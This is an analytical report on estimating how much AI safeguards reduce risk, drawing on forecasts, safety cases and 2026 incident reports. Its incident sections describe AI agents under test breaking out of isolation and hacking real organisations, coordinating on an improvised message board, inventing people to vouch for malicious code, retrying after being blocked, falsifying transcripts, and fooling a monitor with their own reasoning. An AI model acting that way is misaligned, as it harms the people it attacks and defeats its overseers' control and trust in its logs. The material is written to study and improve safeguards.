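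In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put this at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers were also required to keep model weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and a law made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

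| Risk | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, to 2030 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, to 2030 | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between AI developers or states, to 2030 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misaligned AI, to 2030 | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Human-caused epidemic in 2028, if AI helps novices | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |

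The first four rows come from Saeri and colleagues and the last from Williams and colleagues. The two studies' risk levels are not comparable because the studies cover different periods and disasters. Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than cybercrime may already cost in a year.

The reductions in the first four rows are averages over packages that each expert had to imagine. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that more detail, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have had different policies in mind. The first scenario also includes whatever developers already do, so the reductions don't measure the effect of existing safeguards. The 95 per cent interval for the 21.5 per cent figure, 16.9 to 26.4, reflects uncertainty about the experts' average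 answer, and their individual answers varied more widely than that.

The biology figures are more useful because they cover named measures, but the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is the combined effect of both. To divide it between them, researchers need to know the risk with each measure alone. Suppose the risk would be 0.7 per cent with only the AI safeguards and 0.6 per cent with only DNA screening. Introducing the AI safeguards alone would then cut the risk by 0.55 percentage points (their stand-alone value), and removing them from the pair would raise it by 0.2 points (their removal value). The same values for screening would be 0.65 and 0.3. Researchers can calculate all of this by asking each expert for the risk with neither measure, with each alone and with both. They should work out the differences for each expert before averaging, because the difference between two medians may not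 match any expert's opinion.

Experts can also be badly wrong. Most participants in the biology study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of AI help in laboratory work. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were more accurate than the specialists. After the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together.

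That trial can correct beliefs about one step in the chain but cannot show whether the final estimate is right. The forecasters expected that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the chance of an outbreak would only double. If they are right, a safeguard that cancelled the fivefold advantage would halve the risk rather than cut it by 80 per cent.

### What a safeguard does in a safety case

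Risk models estimate how much harm to expect, while a safety case argues that the risk is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case does not depend on safeguards, because it argues that the model is not capable enough to help with an attack. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, which argues that the safeguards will stop people from using the dangerous abilities.

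*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the safeguards keep the assistant from raising expected harm above a set limit. This rests on several smaller claims, including that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, that the hired attackers are at least as capable as the novices, and that the developer corrects any dangerous weakness within a month.

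The argument represents the safeguards as delays. In the main test, hired attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests from a system with refusal training and filters. When the developer would have banned an attacker's account, it tells the attacker and adds a penalty to their time instead, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

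The developer then estimates how many novices would persist for that long. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and each one who gets all the help needed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Getting that help takes 60 days with an unrestricted model, and 50 of the 100 would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year. If refusal training and filters add 60 days, only 20 novices persist and expected successes fall to 0.02 a year. If bans add another 30 days, 12 persist and expected successes fall to 0.012. The removal value of the bans is therefore 0.008 successes a year, or one every 125 years.

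The safety case does not need that figure, but a developer could get it by running the model again without the 30 days. The filters' contribution is harder to isolate, because the hired attackers face them together with refusal training. The bans also depend on the filters to flag suspicious requests, and the developer finds some of the jailbreaks it patches through the same flags. Taking away the filters would therefore remove more than the delay they cause directly.

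Clymer and colleagues simulate the loss of all the safeguards at once. In their example, someone finds a universal jailbreak, and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need a long time to carry out attacks. A developer who reacts within a month therefore has time to restrict access. Running the simulation with one safeguard removed at a time would show how urgently each needs repair. The simulation would not suit attacks that take only days, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge.

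The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model assumes, for example, that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. It therefore leaves out novices who give up for fear of arrest or never start because the identity checks look strict.

Safety cases also use cautious estimates, which can distort how much a safeguard seems to contribute. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000 with a filter and 3 in 10,000 without it, but cautious analysts estimate 2 and 10. Both estimates are valid upper limits, and the first may be enough to show that the system is safe. But subtracting them suggests that the filter reduces the risk by 8 in 10,000, four times the true reduction of 2. If the analysts had overestimated the risk with the filter by more than the risk without it, they would have undervalued the filter instead.

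### Confidence in the argument

A developer who is 95 per cent confident in each claim of a safety case may be much less confident in its conclusion. If the conclusion requires ten such claims to hold, and their chances of being wrong are independent, the developer can be only about 60 per cent confident in it. Reaching 95 per cent would require about 99.5 per cent confidence in every claim. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues identify both this loss of confidence and the assumption of independence as known problems with attempts to quantify safety cases.

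Without that assumption, ten claims held at 95 per cent confidence could justify anything from 50 per cent confidence that all ten are true, if no two would ever be wrong together, to 95 per cent, if they would always be wrong together. Many claims in the example by Clymer and colleagues rest on expert assessment, so one mistaken belief among the experts could undermine several of them. The calculated 60 per cent is therefore too pessimistic, but a long list of supporting claims is also less reassuring than it looks.

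Confidence is also different from risk. A developer who is 60 per cent confident that the risk is below a limit has not said how high it might be in the other 40 per cent of cases. A safeguard's place in the argument doesn't show how much it contributes, either. Identity checks may deter many attackers even if the safety case succeeds without mentioning them. The argument may also depend on a claim that the filters will stay switched on, even if the filters stop very little.

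Engineers in other industries can put a number on one protective function within a larger safety argument. They calculate how much the function must reduce risk and assign it a safety integrity level. Level 1 means cutting the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 2 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that an equivalent for AI could clarify how developers justify their safeguards, and compares it with the levels that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have defined. Those levels describe a model's abilities or the overall protection it needs, so they don't assign a share of the risk reduction to any particular safeguard.

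In the Anthropic tests described earlier, adding two filters to a trained model cut successful attacks from 14 to 0.5 per cent. That 28-fold reduction would put the pair at level 1 for those attacks. But unlike a shut-off valve, the filters face opponents who study them, and the rating would no longer hold once attackers found a technique that worked. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, there are also long-standing reservations about integrity levels, and many quantitative methods are likely to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

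Developers' public statements are further from giving a removal value. OpenAI ranks alignment above monitoring but doesn't show by how much. A developer could meet the standard Anthropic recommends to the industry without estimating the effect of any one safeguard.

### When is a rough number worth having?

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find mistakes. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage hardly changes, someone can find the wrong assumption. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numbers also let people who disagree see whether they differ about the number of attackers, the strength of a filter or the damage from a successful attack. Aviation regulators can require that the worst failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a developer needs numbers to show that it meets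 such a limit.

People may use a number and ignore its uncertainty. A manager choosing which of two safeguards to cut might compare 0.008 with 0.009 and forget that either could be wrong by a factor of ten. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because experts find it hard to judge the size of rare, extreme losses. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, that one accounts for 91 per cent of the damage. A safeguard that stops only the other 99 would block 99 per cent of attacks but leave most of the expected harm in place.

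Even so, some choices can remain sound when the estimates are far off. Suppose the company in the ransomware example has refusal training, and 60 per cent of attackers still get help from AI. Expected damage is then $40.4 million a year. Adding the filter would save $10.2 million, while backups that cut the damage from every attack by 20 per cent would save $8.1 million, so the filter looks slightly better. But if AI adds only a tenth as much damage as the model assumes, the filter saves $1 million and the backups save $4.4 million, because backups also help against attackers who don't use AI. A tenfold error is realistic, given how much the human and simulated experts disagreed.

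Choosing between the filter and better refusal training would be easier. Each prevents a share of the damage that AI adds, so an error in the estimate of that damage changes both benefits by the same proportion and doesn't affect which is larger. A company deciding between the filter and backups should first find out how much AI helps attackers, since measuring the filter more exactly would not settle the choice.

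## What can AI incidents and near misses reveal about which safeguards worked?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents under test had taken hostile action against real organisations. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show how several safeguards performed outside a simulation. All happened during tests of hacking ability, with some protections deliberately switched off.

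The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran without the filters, instructions and automatic review that protect its public products. The agents were also supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched had met on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

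OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake and broke into the systems of three organisations. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

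| Incident | Switched off or missing | Failed | Held | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Filters, product instructions, automatic review | Isolation, the models' training, the response to early alerts | The block on direct internet connections, some access limits at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Filters, live monitoring, clear limits in the instructions | Network settings, the models' training | The software registry's own security, which removed a malicious package after about an hour | Anthropic, in a search after OpenAI's disclosure |
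| AISI | Filters, limits on internet access, live monitoring | The models' training | A maintainer who refused the code | AISI's general security monitoring |

AISI's sandbox is missing from the table because no agent tried to break out of it. Since it was never tested, counting it as a success or a failure would be wrong.

### Switched off, failed or overruled

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about how well the test was isolated, not about how well OpenAI's filters work, because the filters were switched off for the test. Their absence also made the isolation matter more than usual. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

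Safeguards can also be missing outside a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Even if no harm followed, that would reveal little about the filters' value, because contractors are not a representative sample of people who want biological weapons.

In other cases an alarm worked, but people overruled it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test that were using an internal service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents later overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes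 that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In Anthropic's training tasks, human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter more than the new monitor, because faster alerts help little if staff let the run continue.

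After a breach, it can be true of several safeguards that any one of them would have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been sealed. The filters on its public models would also have blocked them, and so would better judgement by the models. Each layer can therefore be fully to blame for a breach, even though the same layers would share the credit for stopping an attack.

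This gives a developer some freedom to choose which layer to blame. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers reran one model, Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the internet was real and found that the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

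### Rerunning the incidents

After an incident, developers can test a safeguard that was not in place by applying it to a recording of the incident. Anthropic did this with three kinds of safeguard that it had not built for the recorded incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
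| Automatic review of actions | Denied 66% | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged the run only because the model had stated the harm |

The filters did best because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they would also have stopped the test, because its opening instructions describe a hacking exercise. The result is therefore good evidence that the filters would hinder a customer who tried to use Claude this way, but it is little help to someone who wants to run a hacking test safely.

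A recording also doesn't show how the model would have reacted to being blocked. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after being blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. Anthropic thinks automatic review would have stopped both, but it did not test how often Mythos 5 would eventually have found a way around it.

Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built those monitors after the incidents, so catching this behaviour was an easier test than catching the next unfamiliar problem will be. The same applies to OpenAI's preliminary finding that the instructions used in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Neither company's earlier tests gave adequate warning of the incidents, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own.

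Reruns can also show how much an outcome depended on luck. The internal research model identified its target as real and stopped, which Anthropic initially took as an encouraging sign. When researchers restarted the same model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that its judgement deserves little credit. Nuclear regulators estimate how close a near miss came to disaster, and reruns offer a way to make similar estimates for AI.

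### Causes that defeat several layers

A single incident can show that two safeguards share a weakness. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning also led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was being done. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions, up from about 1 per cent. Both the model's training and the monitor meant to catch failures of that training had failed because of the same mistaken argument. Testing the monitor on models that reason honestly would not have revealed this shared weakness.

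Impossible tasks are another shared cause. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A task with no legitimate solution gives the model a reason both to break the rules and to probe the isolation, so it tests two layers at once. Some of AISI's agents had also been led to believe they could not succeed within the rules, although others misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

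Wrong settings are also a recurring problem. They opened the connection in all of Anthropic's incidents, caused OpenAI's lapse of 20 September, and gave the agents their head start in AISI's December test. Three organisations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but these cases show that a safety case should not assume the settings are right.

### The attempts nobody counted

To calculate a safeguard's success rate, an investigator needs to know how many attempts it stopped and how many it let through. Incident reports usually contain only the second number. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 attempts to leave a sandbox. The sandbox stops 9,990, a monitor stops eight of the remaining ten, and two become incidents. The incident reports will show two failures for each safeguard and no successes. If the developer also records the eight near misses, the records will show that the monitor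 stopped eight attempts out of ten and the sandbox stopped none, even though the sandbox is much stronger. This is because the records include only attempts that got past the sandbox.

AISI's figures are the most useful of the three because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. There is only one clear success to count for the maintainer, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

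Anthropic's totals show how much a failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first found six bad runs, from three incidents, among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, from January, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which brought the rate to seven bad runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The models were equally dangerous in both calculations, but the second includes many transcripts from work that gave them no opportunity to attack anyone. Calculating how often the models' training failed would require counting only the runs in which a model could reach a real target and had some reason to attack it.

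The count of 700 agents at Hugging Face is misleading in a different way. Agents shared stolen credentials and methods, so the count represents something closer to a few successes that many agents copied than to 700 separate failures of the isolation.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the January case only while collecting transcripts for METR. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

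Better detection can make safety look worse. If 40 incidents happen in a year and people notice a tenth of them, four become known. If better safeguards cut the number of incidents to 20 the next year and better monitoring detects half of them, ten become known. Anyone comparing the two years would also need to know how thoroughly people searched for incidents in each.

### Layers that leave no record

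The effects of safeguards that act early are the hardest to identify, because these safeguards prevent the situations in which incidents could begin. Anthropic suspects that its checks on training tasks prevented worse incidents by removing tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks of the kind the checks are meant to remove. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the models Anthropic had released did.

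This is an ablation test of a layer that no incident report would mention. It probably exaggerates the effect of removing the checks, though, because without them a model would have met the flawed tasks among many sound ones. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in the spring, it flagged a little over 10 per cent of them.

Anthropic also removed an early safeguard that seemed to contribute little. It trained versions of Mythos 5 with and without exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation and staff found that version more pleasant to use, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with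 4.1 for Mythos 5. The original tests had not included the situation where the exercises mattered most, a hacking task with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the target was real.

### What should an incident report contain?

Reporting laws require less information than these organisations volunteered. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most capable models to report the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. They could do this without naming a safeguard. Most of the law's categories of incident also require injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk, so it is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify.

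The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It calls for a root-cause analysis covering any failure or circumvention of safeguards, and for related patterns such as data on near misses. It does not specifically call for information on which safeguards held or how many attempts each one stopped. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

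For measuring contributions, a report would be most useful if it included:

- whether each layer was missing, switched off, overruled, defeated, successful or never reached
- how many attempts each layer faced and stopped over a stated period
- who noticed the problem, how long that took, and who decided whether to stop
- any condition that weakened more than one layer
- the results of rerunning the incident with the missing layers restored, singly and together.

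Someone outside the company also needs to check the answers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read an unusually large amount of material, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but they leave it unclear how well the logging resisted tampering.

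Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would reduce that pressure, because developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting them.

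## Does invisible success weaken the motive to prevent disasters?

A safeguard that prevents an incident usually leaves nothing to report, so the people who built it may get little thanks and struggle to keep it in use. Anthropic dropped its training exercises on impossible tasks partly because they seemed to make little difference. The general pattern is called the preparedness paradox. When people prepare well for a disaster, little harm follows, which makes the preparations look unnecessary.

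Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threat is real. A real threat will cause a disaster unless preparations prevent it, which they do nine times in ten. If people prepare and no disaster follows, the chance that the threat was real falls only to 47 per cent. If nobody had prepared, the absence of a disaster would have proved that there was no threat. The paradox comes from drawing that conclusion even when people did prepare. But the absence of a disaster doesn't vindicate them either, because it barely changes the chance that the threat was real.

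### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing them. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

The best evidence for that view comes from countries that spent little. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States or Britain, yet also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin has made this argument and pointed out that many small businesses did nothing and rarely suffered for it.

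Defenders of the spending reply that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that all of them benefited from work done elsewhere. A software company that corrected its product for American customers could send the same correction to Italy. Late starters could also copy methods that others had paid to develop. Some faults that people missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

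Comparing two countries can miss most of the benefit of corrections they share. Suppose each country would have had 1,000 failures. Software companies prevent 900 in both, and one country then spends heavily and prevents another 80, leaving it with 20 failures and the other with 100. The difference of 80 is a fair estimate of what the extra national spending achieved, but it leaves out the 900 failures that the shared work prevented in each country.

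The critics are therefore probably right that some of the later spending was wasteful, particularly on minor systems that could have been repaired after they failed. But their comparison does not show that the whole effort was unnecessary. It has the same limit as the English study of hospital infections, which estimated what a programme added to practices already spreading.

### What voters reward

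If voters cannot see what preparation achieves, politicians have less reason to pay for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) looked for this effect in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county's vote with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness over the previous three years, allowing for the county's usual leanings and for national swings. Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person predicted a gain of 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, predicted no gain.

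The government's spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in total. Statistical uncertainty alone means the total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The next project might also do less good than the average past one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent.

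It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because its success was invisible. Healy and Malhotra list that explanation but could not test it directly. They found little support for some of the alternatives. Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was probably not that a later president got the credit. Voters also did not respond to the largest projects, so the problem was probably not that most projects were too small to notice.

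Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Cleared streets are visible too, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation. Some voters may simply have been grateful for a cheque. The data cannot separate the effect of gratitude from that of visibility, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) tested the role of visible success more directly, by asking 810 people in 36 villages in Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. The candidates' descriptions varied at random and listed effort separately from results. Participants gave more credit for work on relief than for work on preparedness. But when told that a preparedness plan had limited the damage, they rewarded it about as much as a donation of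 relief funds.

Hartmann concludes that voters value prevention but doubt that it will work. That fits a model by the political scientists Gailmard and Patty, in which voters distrust prevention because they know less than politicians about whether it is needed, and a corrupt politician could profit from it. But Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained the Malawian result. The experiment also told participants whether the plan worked, which real voters usually don't know.

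Americans also say they want more preparedness than their government provides. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person who got no extra information about the benefits gave about 48 per cent to preparedness. Telling people that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion raised the average amount given to preparedness by a little over $5 million. Living through a disaster made no clear difference, but more patient people gave more to preparedness.

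The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* suggests that legislators are wrong to assume the public cares more about relief. That may be true of people's survey answers, but they won't necessarily vote the same way. Respondents give up nothing when they divide an imaginary budget, and the survey itself brings preparedness to mind, whereas voters choosing a president may not think about flood defences at all.

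A disaster can increase public support for prevention, but that support may not last long. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, which may explain part of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it.

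Governments may be able to make preparation visible without waiting for a disaster. In the late 1990s a US programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive because the government did not choose the communities at random. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage there.

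### How organisations stop preventing problems

Companies can neglect prevention even when the people doing the work know its value. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied attempts to improve how companies work, using more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to chemicals. The title is a remark by an engineer at a car company. They describe a "capability trap" that develops in steps:

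1. Output falls short of a target, and managers press staff to produce more.
2. Staff first work longer hours. When they have no more hours to give, they cut maintenance, training and the search for root causes.
3. Output rises at once, because machines and methods take time to deteriorate.
4. Breakdowns and defects then increase, and output falls short again.
5. Managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for prevention.

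Suppose an AI company's monitoring team spends 30 hours a week reviewing alerts, at ten alerts an hour, and another ten hours improving its tools. If managers want 330 reviews a week instead of 300, the team can deliver them immediately by moving three hours from improving tools to reviewing alerts. But if the neglected tools later slow the team to nine alerts an hour, it will complete only 297 reviews in its 33 hours, fewer than before the change.

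Managers often misread the early gain. Repenning and Sterman give an example in which pressure adds the equivalent of six hours of work per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and improvement work. A manager who cannot see the skipped work credits all six hours to greater effort, and overestimates the pressure's effect on effort by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager is likely to blame laziness and press harder.

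Promotions worsen the trap. A company with frequent crises promotes the people who rescue late projects, and someone who prevented a crisis has no rescue to point to. The people it promotes tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that he had got his own position this way.

Escaping the trap usually makes results worse at first. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A team there built a game in which staff managed a simulated plant and could see the effects of several years of neglected maintenance in a few hours. Plants that adopted the programme cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent, while costs rose 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants without it. At a BP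 refinery in Lima, Ohio, costs rose 30 per cent in the first six months of a similar programme, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison at Du Pont was not randomised, so the plants that joined may have been more ready to improve. Repenning and Sterman saw the trap in almost every organisation they studied, but they did not choose those organisations at random, so the case studies cannot show how common it is.

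The cases suggest that a lack of staff motivation was often not the main problem. Workers at Lima had known for eight years how to stop burning off butane, but believed they had neither the time nor the power to do it. When they made the change, it took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. An AI company could likewise have a committed safety staff and still neglect prevention if its managers keep moving those people to urgent work.

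AI catastrophes lack the feedback that helped these plants recover. The Lima refinery had more than 640 pump failures in 1991 and 131 in 1998, so the improvement was easy to see. A company that neglects its protection against a biological attack may see no failure that prompts it to improve until a catastrophic one occurs.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Near misses could supply some of the missing feedback, but people often draw the wrong lesson from them. In one experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one who failed.

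In other experiments, only some participants learned about earlier near misses before making a risky decision, and they tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss lowers the risk people feel without changing the risk they would calculate.

Feeling safer is sometimes reasonable. If a monitor stops an AI agent that has escaped from its sandbox, the developer learns that the monitor worked and the sandbox failed. If the agent stops for no clear reason, the developer learns only that the sandbox failed. Anthropic's own reruns later showed that the company had at first confused these two cases when its internal research model broke off an attack.

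How people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became more complacent about hazards such as hurricanes, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. An incident report that states how often the same events would have ended badly is therefore likely to encourage more precautions than one that stresses the good outcome. However, these experiments mostly measured single decisions, and the effect of a vivid report on a company may fade as quickly as concern about the levees seems to have faded in New Orleans.

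### Effort when others share the task

People also tend to work less hard when their work is pooled with other people's, which psychologists call social loafing. Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found the effect across many tasks and kinds of people. In their account, people work hard when they expect their effort to improve the group's performance and expect better performance to bring about something they value. Layered safeguards can weaken the first expectation, because someone who thinks another layer will stop the attack anyway has less reason to perfect their own.

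Loafing shrinks or disappears when others can identify each person's work, when each person contributes something different, and when the task matters to the people doing it. People who expect their partners to do badly at an important task may work harder to make up for it, so an engineer who distrusts the other safeguards might try harder than one who works alone. Much of this research used short tasks with low stakes, so it is a weak guide to how people behave over years in a career they chose.

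A company can give people distinct shares of the work without calculating how much each person reduces the risk. For instance, it can make one named person responsible for whether the filter catches requests hidden in computer code. That person's work is then identifiable, even if nobody knows how many catastrophes it prevents.

Seeing who benefits from their work can also motivate people. In *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) studied people who phoned former students to ask for donations to a university. Some callers briefly met a student whose scholarship the donations had paid for. A month later, these callers were spending more than twice as long on the phone and raising more than twice as much money as before, while the other callers showed no such change.

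The builders of an AI safeguard can't meet the people it protects, since nobody knows who would have died without it. A second study, *The Significance of Task Significance* (2008), comes closer to this situation. Grant had some lifeguards read stories about other lifeguards who had saved swimmers, while others read about how the job could benefit them personally. The first group later volunteered for more hours. Lifeguards may rarely need to rescue anyone, but reading about someone else's rescue was enough to show them what the work was for. Both studies were small, and neither followed people for years.

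Reminding people of what they cannot do may discourage them. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) found in *Pseudoinefficacy* that people felt less good about helping a child when they were also thinking of children they could not help, even though the help was worth just as much to the child who received it. A researcher who makes one company's model safer might feel discouraged by all the models that remain unsafe. But the experiments were mainly about the warm feeling that comes from giving, and people may do a job well without it.

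### Do AI safety workers lose heart?

No published study appears to have measured whether people who work on AI safety try less hard, burn out sooner or leave more often because their successes are invisible. The argument that they do is an inference from evidence about voters, factories, fundraisers and laboratory volunteers.

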